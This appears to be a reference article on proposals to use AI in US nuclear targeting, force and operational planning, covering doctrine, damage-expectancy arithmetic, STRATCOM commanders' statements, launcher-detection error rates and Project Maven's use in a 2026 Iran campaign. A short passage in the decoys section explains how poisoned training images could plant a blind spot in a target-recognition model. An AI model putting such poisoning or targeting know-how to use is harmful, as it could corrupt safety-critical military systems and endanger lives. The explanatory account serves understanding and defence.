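# Proposed uses of AI in nuclear targeting, force planning and operational planning

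## How nuclear targeting and planning work

Nuclear planning is the staff work in which a nuclear-armed state decides, usually long before any war, what its weapons could strike, which weapons it would use and how they would reach their targets. In the United States, the military's Strategic Command (STRATCOM) does most of this work and would direct nuclear operations if the President ordered a strike. Military officials and outside analysts have proposed using artificial intelligence (AI) for many parts of the job, from finding missile launchers in satellite images to drafting strike options. Most of these proposals concern preparation and advice, well before any launch order.

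Central planning of this kind began as a way to coordinate the Navy and the Air Force. In the 1950s the Navy started to deploy submarine-launched missiles alongside the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles, and the two services set up a joint targeting staff. In 1961 that staff produced the Single Integrated Operational Plan, a master plan that set both services' forces against one set of targets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). STRATCOM was established in 1992 and has its headquarters at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska. The government publishes the general procedure that STRATCOM's planners follow, but not the plans themselves. Most of the specific details of nuclear planning are classified, according to the U.S. Air Force's doctrine on nuclear operations (2020).

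### From guidance to a target list

The President issues written directives that set strategic objectives and broad rules for using nuclear weapons. The Secretary of Defense turns these into more detailed planning guidance, which the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, refines into instructions for STRATCOM. Planners choose targets to meet the objectives set in this guidance. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine for nuclear operations (2020) lists the documents at each level.

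Planners then need intelligence on what adversary leaders value and how they weigh what they stand to gain or lose by acting or holding back. They also need intelligence on the adversary's forces and facilities, including their weak points. Analysts identify each facility's function and assess how its loss would affect the system around it. STRATCOM and the regional commands nominate and vet candidate targets, then select from them.

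Once a facility is on the list, the Defense Intelligence Agency assesses how well it would withstand a nuclear explosion. *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a U.S. Department of Defense handbook chapter, describes how structural engineers build a numerical model of the target from intelligence about its design and materials. The model may be very crude or very detailed, depending partly on the target's importance. The engineers calculate the target's response across a wide range of explosive yields and reduce the result to a "vulnerability number", which goes into a national database.

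The target list can include both counterforce and countervalue targets. Counterforce targets are an enemy's military capabilities, such as missile silos, submarine and bomber bases, and command centres. Many of these are hardened, buried or mobile, so striking them takes a large number of accurate weapons of different types. Countervalue targets are the industries, resources and institutions that sustain a war effort, and are generally easier to destroy. US doctrine applies the law of armed conflict to both. Planners must direct weapons at military objectives, must not plan attacks expected to cause excessive harm to civilians, and must involve military lawyers.

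### Assigning weapons

In the next step, called weaponeering, planners compare what a weapon can do with what a target can withstand. They choose a yield, a height of burst and an aim point, known as the desired ground zero. Where they can, they place the aim point so that one weapon damages several targets. They may also move it away from a target's centre, or choose a smaller yield, to spare civilians or friendly troops nearby.

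The standard measure of success is damage expectancy, the probability that a weapon will arrive and do at least the specified level of damage. It is a product of simpler probabilities:

- probability of arrival = weapon system reliability × prelaunch survivability × probability to penetrate
- damage expectancy = probability of arrival × probability of damage

Reliability is the chance that the warhead and its delivery system work. Prelaunch survivability is the chance that the weapon survives an enemy strike, and probability to penetrate is the chance that it gets past air defences. Probability of damage is the chance that the weapon damages the target once it has arrived and exploded, and depends on its yield, accuracy and height of burst.

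In a hypothetical example, a weapon with a reliability of 0.90, a survivability of 0.95 and a probability to penetrate of 0.90 has a probability of arrival of about 0.77. Multiplying that by a probability of damage of 0.90 gives a damage expectancy of about 0.69. A planner who needs a higher damage expectancy can assign a second weapon to the same target, a technique called layering. Two such weapons would give about 0.91 if their failures were independent, but two missiles of the same type can share a fault. Planners can reduce that problem by cross-targeting, which means using weapons from different delivery platforms, such as a land-based missile and a submarine-launched one.

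The U.S. Department of Defense bases the reliability figure on test data. But survivability and penetration depend on what the enemy does, so a planner has to make assumptions about who strikes first and how well the defences work. If those assumptions are wrong, a program can multiply the numbers correctly and still give a misleading answer.

Targeting consists of target selection and weapon assignment. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define it, for all types of weapons, as selecting and prioritising targets and matching the appropriate response to them.

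### Turning assignments into strike options

Operational planning turns a list of weapons and aim points into a plan that crews could carry out, by setting routes, timing, sequence and supporting forces. Planners have to know which submarines, missiles and bombers are available, how long each takes to get ready, which countries the missiles and bombers would fly over and how long the flights would take. Bombers may need refuelling aircraft, and perhaps other aircraft to suppress air defences along the way. Planners may have to change the original weapon assignments to meet these constraints.

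Planners have to space out the arrival times of nuclear weapons because one detonation can spoil the effect of another weapon arriving nearby, a problem they call fratricide. In most joint operations, the services write their own supporting plans, but in nuclear operations, according to the U.S. Air Force, STRATCOM plans down to the individual sortie, a single mission by a single aircraft.

The handbook calls this stage "force planning", but that phrase also commonly means deciding how many weapons and delivery systems of each kind a country should have, and how ready to keep them. The broader meaning is more useful, and the stage the handbook describes is better treated as part of operational planning. Force planning in the broader sense happens alongside the chain of stages, on a cycle of years. It determines which weapons operational planners have, and the planners' needs in turn shape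 arguments about the size of the force. STRATCOM's commander develops requirements for US nuclear forces, and General Anthony Cotton, who held the post until 2025, argued for more delivery vehicles, including the B-21 bomber, to meet a changing threat.

Planning produces a set of strike options, each tied to an objective. The Air Force describes escalation control, which means keeping a limited strike from leading to a larger exchange, as perhaps the most difficult task planners face. In its doctrine, it warns them against "mirror imaging", or assuming that another country's leaders will reason as Americans would.

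### Choice, execution and reassessment

Only the President can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. In a crisis, the President would deliberate with the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, STRATCOM's commander and other advisers, and might consult allies. The briefing would cover how likely an option is to achieve its aim, and its diplomatic, strategic, operational and legal implications. Much of this information would therefore come from earlier planning, including damage expectancies and casualty estimates that a staff calculated under its own assumptions.

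After forces carry out the ordered option, intelligence staffs assess the physical effect on each target, any harm beyond it and the overall effect on the adversary's military activity. The sensors they use serve other purposes in peacetime, so doctrine calls for an advance plan to reassign some of them when hostilities begin. Planners use the results to determine which targets survived and what may need another strike. They can then repeat the process from target selection while the war continues.

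### Preplanned options and adaptive planning

The same chain can run slowly in peacetime or quickly in a crisis. A preplanned option is one that staff have already prepared and analysed against specific targets, so that a leader can choose it when needed. Adaptive planning means making or changing a plan as events unfold, so that leaders can strike targets that are new, have moved or were previously unknown.

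Preplanning gives staff time in peacetime to find gaps in the intelligence, estimate how well an option would work, look for unintended consequences and discuss the choices with decision-makers. Because this work is done before a crisis, the response can be fast while control stays centralised. However, a plan can become outdated after it is finished. Truck-mounted launchers, unlike missile silos, may have moved, and the forces assigned to the strike may have been lost.

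Adaptive planning deals with that by fitting strikes on emerging targets into an existing plan, modifying a plan that resembles the crisis at hand, or writing a new one, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Under the 2019 edition of the same doctrine, *Nuclear Operations*, forces are ready to execute preplanned options, adaptively planned options or a combination. But planners who rework a strike in a hurry have less time for the analysis of effectiveness and side effects that justified preplanning.

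Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force lieutenant general, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that a leader deciding whether to launch on warning of an incoming attack might have only minutes, while deliberation in other crises could last days or weeks. This distinction is relevant to any claim that planners need faster software, because saving an hour matters far more in some scenarios than in others.

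### Where planning sits in command and control

Planning depends on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the larger system of people, procedures, facilities, equipment and communications that leaders use to monitor events, plan, make decisions and direct nuclear forces. The U.S. Department of Defense and the Joint Chiefs both give NC3 five functions. Shanahan briefly defines each one, but he assigns them to command and control itself and treats NC3 as the means of performing them. The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, a public statement of nuclear policy, also lists five functions but words them differently.

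| Function | What it covers | Nearest wording in the 2022 Review |
|---|---|---|
| Situation monitoring | Collecting, assessing and sharing information on forces, possible targets and world events | Detection, warning and attack characterization |
| Planning | Developing and modifying plans for using nuclear weapons | Adaptive nuclear planning |
| Decision-making | Assessment, review and consultation about their use | Decision-making conferencing |
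| Force direction | Carrying out decisions to execute or terminate a strike, or to disable or destroy weapons | Receiving and executing Presidential orders |
| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying the forces | Enabling the management and direction of forces |

The last two rows match only loosely, because the Review's final item covers direction as well as management. In *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) interpret the Review's phrase "adaptive nuclear planning" as a move towards AI tools that continuously generate and re-rank strike options. The Review's passage on NC3 does not mention AI, and the nearest it comes is a promise of "advanced decision support technology". Adaptive planning was also established doctrine by 2019. The phrase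 shows that the Pentagon considers replanning in a crisis an essential function, but not what software should do it.

Other nuclear states organise these functions differently and publish much less about them. Saltini and colleagues describe the Russian and American systems as vast, inherited from the Cold War and each under a single decision-maker, and China's as simpler and easier to equip with new technology. India's prime minister chairs a Political Council, which an Executive Council supports. Pakistan's prime minister leads its National Command Authority, which relies on the Strategic Plans Division. These descriptions don't show how the countries' staffs choose targets or build options, so the American chain is a poor guide to what a Chinese or Pakistani planner would want from AI.

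### Three kinds of software called AI

Officials and journalists use "AI" for programs that work in quite different ways. The oldest are fixed-rule programs, in which a programmer has written out the steps and the same input always gives the same output. Optimisation programs, which search for the arrangement that scores best on a stated measure, usually belong in this group too. They are well suited to weapon assignment because planners can express the goal and constraints as numbers, and computers have helped with this task for decades. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon, maintains modelling tools that help planners estimate a strike's effects on friendly and enemy forces, and these tools also do this conventional kind of calculation.

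Machine learning programs derive their rules from data. Given many labelled satellite images, a program can learn to pick out a mobile missile launcher without anyone having defined what one looks like. Its answer is an estimate, which may be poor when the terrain, weather or camouflage differs from its training examples.

A large language model is a machine-learning system that is trained on text and can summarise, draft and answer questions. In planning, it would be suited to condensing intelligence reports into a first draft for an analyst to correct. The draft may read well but contain a claim that none of the reports supports. In September 2025 Shanahan judged even the most advanced of these models too brittle, skewed and opaque for the intelligence analysis behind nuclear decisions. He also worried that their output could reach nuclear planners through assessments that do not disclose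 its use.

Even specialist writing sometimes blurs the line between fixed-rule programs and machine learning. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, Mishra and Reiner (2025) class expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement, among those whose output is fixed by their input, but then describe them as using machine learning and improving with experience. The difference matters to a planning staff because it affects how they can check a program's output. An engineer can trace a fixed-rule program's answer back through its rules and inputs. Testing an image classifier means measuring how often it errs on images it was not trained on, and checking a language model's summary means comparing each claim with the reports it came from.

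## What officials have asked AI to do, and why

The officers in charge of American nuclear planning want AI mainly to help their overloaded staff. The public record consists largely of speeches and statements to Congress by two successive STRATCOM commanders, General Anthony Cotton and Admiral Richard Correll. Both favour wider use of AI and say that people must keep making the key decisions, but they rarely name specific planning tasks for it.

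### Cotton's statements, 2024 and 2025

On 28 October 2024 in Omaha, Cotton told the specialists who build and run the Pentagon's intelligence networks that STRATCOM was developing AI-enabled tools for decision support (Cotton 2024, *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*). Decision-support software gathers, analyses or presents information and options for a person who decides. STRATCOM's tools were meant to help leaders in complex situations with little time. Cotton also wanted machines to replace manual data entry wherever possible. He did not say which decisions the tools would support or which stage of planning they would serve.

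He said AI could inform decisions but must never make them. He also called for research into cascading effects of AI models, unexpected behaviour and the "indirect integration" of AI into nuclear decision-making. Shanahan's worry about undisclosed language-model output concerns one form of indirect integration.

Some people took the speech to mean that Cotton wanted AI to make nuclear decisions. He rejected that reading three weeks later at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. According to the transcript, CSIS's *Sea, Land, Air, and NC3* (2024), he directly named two tasks for AI: handling the products of intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), such as satellite images, and tracking the status of his own forces. He also wanted help for what he called "my planning shop", whose staff could not get through all the data they had.

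Both tasks supply inputs to a strike option, namely where the targets are and which forces are available to hit them. Cotton imagined a President giving him an objective and asking how to meet it, and said he would rather return with options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. He offered these times as an illustration and cited no measurements. The example presumably concerns a request that no preplanned option fits, since a President could choose an existing option without waiting.

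This time he expressed the limit through a joke about the WOPR, the computer in the film *WarGames* that nearly starts a nuclear war. He said STRATCOM had no such machine and never would, and that he did not want a machine presenting forces to the President. By his account, software may assemble the material, but an officer presents the options. This leaves open how much the officer could check in a couple of minutes.

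Cotton's written statement to the Senate in March 2025, *Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton* (Cotton, 2025), was less specific about planning. In it, he promised that STRATCOM would use AI and machine learning to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". The clearest application in that passage was network defence, where AI would help staff understand what was happening on NC3 networks and respond in time. He pledged to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a President's decision to begin or end nuclear use. Because the pledge covers "informing", it applies to some of the staff work that comes before a decision, although Cotton did not list which work counts as critical. He did not mention AI in his spoken opening at that day's hearing, which is included in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense Authorization Request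 for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

More junior officers have described a wider range of support work. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* reported that a group from the Air Force and Space Force discussed AI in NC3 at a 2025 Air & Space Forces Association symposium. Besides faster decisions, they mentioned delivering orders quickly and securely, processing intelligence, and managing maintenance and logistics. They wanted people to be in the loop or at least "on" it. "On the loop" usually means that a person supervises a process and can step in but doesn't have to take part in each step, which is a looser standard than the one Cotton gave the Senate.

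### Correll's statements, 2025 and 2026

Correll kept up his predecessor's interest in the subject. Early in his command, he argued that STRATCOM should use better data to gain an advantage in decisions and then in war, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World*, but he did not specify a particular task. He testified on the command's posture before the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) in March, and in August he returned to AI in two speeches.

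At STRATCOM's annual Deterrence Symposium in Omaha, Correll listed several modernisation efforts under way at once, including integrating AI and autonomous systems, replacing all three legs of the nuclear triad (land-based missiles, submarines and bombers) and renewing NC3. Salem (2026) reported in *STRATCOM* that Correll thought future military success would depend on integrating technology, and that innovation alone would not be enough. His remark about AI was too general to show how he wanted planners to use it.

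In a speech to the intelligence networks conference in Tampa that year, Correll named five functions in which AI could bring an advantage: sensing, analysis, planning, logistics, and command and control. He said that AI could flag signs of change long before a human analyst would spot them, which would leave more time to warn leaders. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* also reported his interest in decision-support tools and in wargaming systems that quickly model missions. He added that AI would not replace people for key decisions.

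Wargaming goes beyond what Cotton had asked for at CSIS. A program that sorts images or tracks bombers describes what already exists, whereas a wargame estimates what would happen if someone acted. "Modelling missions" could mean only calculating whether aircraft would reach their targets, or also predicting how an adversary's leaders would respond to a strike. The reported remarks do not make clear which Correll meant, and the second is much harder to test.

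### The reasons they give

The most concrete reason is the volume of data. Cotton told CSIS that terabytes of information would go to waste if his staff kept working in the old way, because they lacked the capacity to use it all. This is a plausible case for machine learning, especially for satellite images, which are numerous and involve much repetitive work. But Cotton had also said in Omaha that data arrived in incompatible formats, that new systems waited a long time for security approval to run on military networks, and that some organisations treated data as their own property. Nearly two years later, Correll was still complaining that individual agencies and commands kept intelligence to themselves. Part of the problem is therefore administrative, because an image classifier can only process the images it is given.

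A second reason is to save time, as in Cotton's wish to give the President options in minutes. Correll warned in Tampa that adversaries could also use advanced AI to support targeting in ways that "compress decision timelines and increase escalation risks", according to Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says*. Russia and China could find American targeting tools just as threatening.

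Officials also point to the age of the equipment. Cotton told CSIS that NC3 consists of more than 200 systems, and that the Air Force held about 68 per cent of the architecture. He compared the older weapons to a 1960s car, which its owner has to keep tuning by hand, while a modern car detects many of its own faults. When the officers at the 2025 symposium mentioned maintenance, they may have been thinking of the heavy burden that old equipment places on its crews. But ageing equipment is a reason to buy replacements whether or not they use AI. In his 2025 statement, Cotton treated modernisation more as an opportunity to add AI, since new digital engineering tools could help bring it into the nuclear systems architecture.

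The strategic argument is that the United States now has to deter two major nuclear powers, China and Russia, at once. In *Statement of Dr. Robert Kadlec* (2026), Kadlec, the assistant secretary responsible for nuclear deterrence policy, told a House subcommittee that the country had never faced this challenge before. Cotton had told senators the same thing a year earlier, and added that China and Russia were increasingly cooperating. In his written statement, he put China's arsenal at more than 600 deliverable warheads, with over 1,000 forecast by 2030, and counted 320 silos in its new missile fields. Russia had 310 intercontinental missiles and about 1,550 deployed strategic warheads.

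These numbers make a planner's work harder. Each new silo is a possible aim point. A missile assigned to a Russian target is not available for a Chinese one, and a plan for war with one country has to leave enough forces to deter the other. Cotton also warned that simultaneous conflicts would complicate escalation. He did not explain which of these problems AI would solve. In Omaha he described the two adversaries and then turned to information technology in general. When Senator Deb Fischer asked him in 2025 about a strategy to match the growing threat, including the forces it would need, he credited a cross-functional team he had set up when he took command and did not mention AI.

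Officials link AI more directly to combining conventional and nuclear operations. The government's nuclear employment strategy requires planners to include non-nuclear capabilities where these can support deterrence. These capabilities may include conventional missiles, cyber operations, space systems and electronic warfare. Cotton argued in 2024 that superior AI would allow conventional and nuclear forces to be combined more effectively. By March 2025 STRATCOM was partway through a two-year test with seven other commands, the Joint Staff and three of the services. The test was meant to work out how staffs should develop combined options in peacetime that they could refine in a crisis.

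Such an option has to draw on records from many organisations. A regional command may know where a conventional missile unit is and what it can reach, while STRATCOM holds the plan for the nuclear bombers. If the records disagree, somebody has to find the conflict before the two forces interfere with each other. Cotton warned in Omaha that contradictory or disjointed data could mislead senior leaders. Software could help compare the records, but it would also need some way to determine which one was right.

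The last reason is fear of falling behind. Cotton claimed in 2024 that the United States was ahead of its adversaries in AI and had to extend its lead, but gave no evidence for the comparison. Correll went further in Tampa, saying that the first nation to harness AI responsibly across his five functions "will have a profound, possibly existential advantage". He was speaking about military operations as a whole. The claim is harder to apply to nuclear planning, because a country that drafts strike options faster than its rival still faces any of the rival's missiles that would survive the strike.

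An advantage in sensing could matter more. Shanahan warns that AI-enhanced systems able to reliably locate submerged ballistic missile submarines could undermine a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate with its second-strike force, the nuclear weapons it expects to survive an attack. Correll's word "responsibly" also complicates the idea of a race, because a competitor might not take the time to test a tool properly. He told the Tampa audience that they had to shape AI to preserve human judgement and reduce the risk of miscalculation.

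### Different ways to classify the uses

Officials and analysts categorize the field differently, and some of their schemes obscure planning. STRATCOM assesses NC3 under the headings "Detect, Decide, Direct". As Cotton explained in 2025, "Detect" covers the radars, satellites and intelligence sources that provide warning and show the status of forces. "Decide" covers the systems that give leaders enough time to consider their options, and "Direct" covers those that carry their decisions to the forces. Choosing targets and writing plans in peacetime has no separate heading.

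Shanahan uses the five functions in nuclear doctrine, which treat planning and decision-making separately. This helps to distinguish a program that drafts an option from one that advises a President on whether to choose it. Correll's list in Tampa is organised by type of work, so a program that analyses images would go under sensing or analysis whether its results went into a nuclear or a conventional plan. That suits a command trying to combine the two, but it makes nuclear uses harder to identify.

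A list of tasks is more practical for a planning staff because each task needs different data and can go wrong in different ways. The list also makes gaps in the official statements easier to see. For example, Saltini and colleagues expect continuous re-ranking of strike options, but this is their inference, not an official request. The following table separates such inferences from the two commanders' remarks described above.

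| Task | Official statement | Analysts' inference | Public evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and tracking targets | Cotton wanted more efficient handling of ISR products; Correll said AI could flag signs of change early | Shanahan worries that language-model output could reach planners through intelligence assessments | Neither commander named a tool in nuclear use |
| Assigning weapons to targets | Correll named planning in general; neither commander singled out this calculation | The re-ranking that Saltini and colleagues expect could involve repeating it | Computers have helped for decades, using conventional software |
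| Deciding the size and readiness of the force | Cotton wanted AI to help track force status, which is only an input to these decisions | Shanahan warns that AI able to find submarines could undermine confidence in retaliation | Cotton credited a staff team with the review of US forces |
| Building and revising strike options | Cotton wanted options ready in minutes instead of hours | Saltini and colleagues expect tools that generate options continuously | Cotton described decision-support tools as under development in 2024 |
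| Forecasting an adversary's response | Correll wanted wargaming systems that quickly model missions | — | STRATCOM sponsors two wargames a year; Cotton did not describe AI in them |

Cotton and Correll were clearest about what they wanted at the start of the process, when staff collect information, and at the end, when they present options. They said much less about the calculations in between. This may be because weapon assignment already relies on established software, which gives a commander less reason to ask for something new. They may also have wanted to keep the plans secret, since a detailed request could reveal how they work.

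### How far adoption has gone

Statements by Cotton and Correll suggest that adoption is at an early stage. In October 2024, Cotton spoke of tools under development and said that STRATCOM had a long way to go in making its data usable. In a written statement five months later, he was still describing what the command "will" do. He needed data scientists who knew AI, and advanced computing platforms that could work at several levels of classification. The same day, he told senators that STRATCOM was under a hiring freeze, though it could apply for waivers. Civilians made up about 65 per cent of its headquarters staff.

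In August 2026, Correll said the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in integrating and deploying new technology. He said programs often failed to mature and the military needed to work harder to turn demonstrations into tools that a commander would refuse to deploy without. He was talking about military technology broadly, so his remarks don't show how STRATCOM's own nuclear tools were progressing. In these remarks, neither Correll nor Cotton named an AI system in service for targeting, force planning or drafting nuclear strike options.

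Other military uses of AI appear to be further along than nuclear ones. The analysts Scharre and Depp wrote in June 2026 that nuclear uses are secondary to other military uses. GovCIO Media reports that nearly two million people use GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that gives staff access to AI models. That figure is weak evidence about nuclear planning, because staff can use the platform to draft a memo or summarise a document without connecting it to any nuclear system.

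Some use may also be secret. Cotton told CSIS that he was probably one of the first US combatant commanders to issue a formal document on what his staff should and should not do with AI. His remarks don't show whether he issued it because staff were already using AI or because he expected them to start soon.

### Other nuclear states

American officials have said little about how other countries use AI in nuclear planning. Cotton told his Omaha audience that adversaries were advancing their AI capabilities, but he did not link the claim to a Chinese or Russian planning tool. Correll warned that potential adversaries could use AI to support targeting, but his examples of what states were already trying came from information warfare, such as deepfakes and influence campaigns. Both men were arguing for more American effort, so they had a reason to stress rivals' progress.

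In November 2024, Chinese President Xi Jinping and US President Joe Biden publicly affirmed that people should stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. This commitment does not rule out using AI in earlier work, such as finding targets and drafting plans, so it is little evidence of whether Chinese planners use AI for those tasks.

Britain and France are American allies with their own nuclear forces. Cotton described close relations with both, but told CSIS that the United States does not share its current NC3 system with allies. Even if STRATCOM added an AI planning tool to that system, British and French planners would not necessarily have it. In their remarks, neither Cotton nor Correll identified an AI tool in either country's nuclear planning.

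## Finding and tracking targets

Cotton's most specific request was for help with surveillance data, and the US military already uses AI for this work on a large scale in conventional operations. To hold a missile launcher at risk, meaning to be able to destroy it if ordered, a planner first has to know where it is. AI can shorten the search by narrowing down where to look, but it is much worse at proving that the search has missed nothing.

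### From sensor to target record

The inputs are satellite and drone images, radar, intercepted signals and open sources such as commercial photographs. Synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from reflected radio waves, works at night and through cloud. An intercepted message may show that a missile unit is active but not exactly where it is. Saltini and colleagues describe a target database that continuously merges new reconnaissance with historical records, although they inferred parts of their account from open sources.

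An image-recognition program typically cuts a large picture into small tiles and scores how closely each one resembles a target, such as a missile launcher. A tile that scores above a threshold counts as a detection. Lowering the threshold finds more launchers but also mistakes more lorries for launchers. The program may then classify each detected vehicle by type.

Next, tracking software links observations over time. To decide whether a vehicle photographed at noon is the one a radar detected at two o'clock, it checks whether the vehicle could have covered the distance and whether its size and signals match. An error can make two launchers look like one, or one look like two.

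The output is an updated target record that gives the object's type, its location, when a sensor last saw it and a confidence level. About 80 per cent of the records labelled with 80 per cent confidence should turn out to be right, and testers have to check this against known cases. Confidence should also fall as the record ages. An analyst then reviews the evidence and confirms the record, rejects it or asks for another look. Deciding how much the target matters is a separate step.

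### Fixed sites, mobile launchers and submarines

Missile silos and bomber bases are the easiest targets to find because they stay in one place. Once analysts have located them, the main task for software is to compare new images with old ones and flag changes, such as a new road or a building with a new purpose. The typical error is an outdated description of a site whose coordinates are correct.

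The last known location of a truck-mounted launcher goes out of date as the launcher moves. If it can average 40 kilometres an hour, then half an hour after the last sighting it could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. After an hour, the area is four times as large. Roads and terrain narrow the search, and a model trained on past movements might narrow it further, but only a new observation can confirm where the launcher is.

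In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control at the US National Security Council, gives the example of a launcher somewhere in a forest. If the intelligence was slightly dated and a nuclear weapon missed, or nobody could tell whether it had hit, the United States might need to use two or three weapons on that target.

Submarines are even harder to find because cameras can't see them deep under water, so searchers depend largely on sound and other faint traces. Proponents hope AI could pick out a weak signal by combining data from many sensors. Saltini and colleagues suggest that some of this data could come from the US Navy's Undersea Constellation, a concept for a network of underwater sensors, uncrewed vehicles and communication links. The Washington Times (2024) reported testimony to a congressional commission on China forecasting that AI would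 process sensor data to track mobile missiles and submarines, especially in combination with quantum sensors, but the newspaper gave no test result to support the forecast.

A program can help assess damage by comparing images taken before and after a strike, and other sensors can confirm that a nuclear weapon exploded. Vaddi notes that in a general nuclear war, a weapon aimed at one target might also destroy the target next to it, and that people would struggle to keep track of what was left. Software could quickly update the list of remaining targets. But a picture of a collapsed tunnel entrance does not show whether an intact launcher is behind it.

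### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate detector has trouble with rare objects. In a hypothetical example, 100,000 image tiles cover a region, and 50 of them contain one launcher each. The detector finds 95 per cent of the launchers and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the other tiles.

- true detections = 50 × 0.95 = 47.5
- false detections = 99,950 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000
- share of alerts that are real = 47.5 ÷ (47.5 + 1,000) ≈ 4.5%

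Fewer than one alert in 20 is real, because empty tiles far outnumber launchers. The program would still save an analyst a lot of work by cutting the number of tiles to check from 100,000 to about 1,050. It would be dangerous only if someone treated its alerts as a target list.

If the program has a 95 per cent chance of finding each launcher, independently of the others, its chance of finding all 50 is 0.95 to the 50th power, or about 8 per cent. On average it would miss two or three.

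More looks can help, but how much depends on how staff combine them. The table uses the same invented error rates and assumes that the launchers do not move and that each look is independent.

| Rule for an alert | Launchers found | False detections | Share of alerts that are real | Chance of finding all 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One look | 47.5 | 1,000 | 4.5% | 8% |
| Two looks, either one detects | 49.9 | 1,989 | 2.4% | 88% |
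| Two looks, both must detect | 45.1 | 10 | 82% | 0.6% |
| Three looks, at least two detect | 49.6 | 30 | 62% | 70% |

Requiring two detections removes almost all the false alarms but makes a complete search much less likely. Accepting either detection makes a complete search more likely but increases false alarms. A third look improves both results over a single look, but it takes more sensor time, during which a real launcher might move.

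The weak assumption is that misses are independent. A second photograph will miss a launcher in a tunnel for the same reason as the first. If every miss were repeated in this way, the chance of finding all 50 launchers would stay at 8 per cent however many pictures the satellites took. A different type of sensor helps more because it is less likely to fail for the same reason, although radar can't detect a launcher in a deep tunnel either.

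### Decoys and corrupted data

Decoys produce false alarms that a second look may not remove. Suppose the adversary in the example puts out 50 dummy launchers that fool the program as often as real ones trigger it. If an alert requires a detection on both looks, staff would receive about 45 alerts from real launchers, 45 from dummies and 10 ordinary false alarms. The share of alerts that come from real launchers would fall from 82 to 45 per cent. A heat or radio sensor might expose a plain dummy, but the adversary could add a heater or a transmitter.

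Camouflage makes a real launcher look like something else. A disguise might fool an image model but not a person, or the reverse.

Data poisoning happens earlier, while engineers are training the model. An adversary who slipped doctored pictures into the training set could teach the model to ignore launchers painted with a certain pattern. The model might then do well in peacetime tests, because none of the test images contained the pattern, but fail in a war.

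An adversary could also feed false reports or fabricated images to a model that works properly. On ChinaTalk, Vaddi mentioned the worry that AI would create new ways to plant false information, but he thought scholars had perhaps focused too much on cyber vulnerabilities, given AI's still limited role in nuclear decision support. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department, replied that AI can also help detect fakes. This defence works best when the program can check against a source that the forger does not control.

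### Project Maven and the war with Iran

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. At first, the software searched hours of drone video for possible targets, according to Breaking Defense. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. Palantir's platform, the Maven Smart System, now shows detections from image-recognition models and other intelligence on one map. In live video, a yellow box appears around a possible target and analysts review the label, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* In 2024 the version at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

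The Maven Smart System has spread quickly. More than 100,000 personnel were using it by September 2026 (Harper, 2026), and the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands the following month.

An executive at Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a day's worth of the company's images. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, recalled that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. That comparison, published in 2024 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, measures staffing in an exercise, so it gives little evidence of how many of the system's detections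 were correct.

US forces used the Maven Smart System in the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. They hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what CSIS says was possible before Maven. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that defense officials said they had used the system to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets within 96 hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

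A CENTCOM spokesman said that AI did the initial screening of incoming data so that analysts could focus on higher-level analysis and verification, according to a news report that Jewish World Review reposted. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war. The software's contribution is therefore hard to separate from that of a large air force with target lists prepared before the first strike.

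The strike totals also don't show how uneven the campaign's results were. About five weeks in, US forces had struck more than 12,300 targets. *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*, by Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues, cites three sources who described intelligence that roughly half of Iran's missile launchers were still intact. Iran had spent decades preparing tunnels and caves for its launchers, and crews fired and moved before US forces could track them. The Pentagon's spokesman called the report "completely wrong". The White House said that Iranian missile and drone attacks had fallen by 90 per cent, which could be true even if many launchers survived, because crews do not fire while they are hiding.

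Part of the dispute was over whether to count launchers that strikes had buried but not destroyed. The American estimate may have included them. Israel left them out and put the share of working launchers at only 20 to 25 per cent. US officials struggled to work out how many launchers had been inside the bunkers and caves they hit, and Iranian forces dug some out and used them again, according to Ynetnews (2026).

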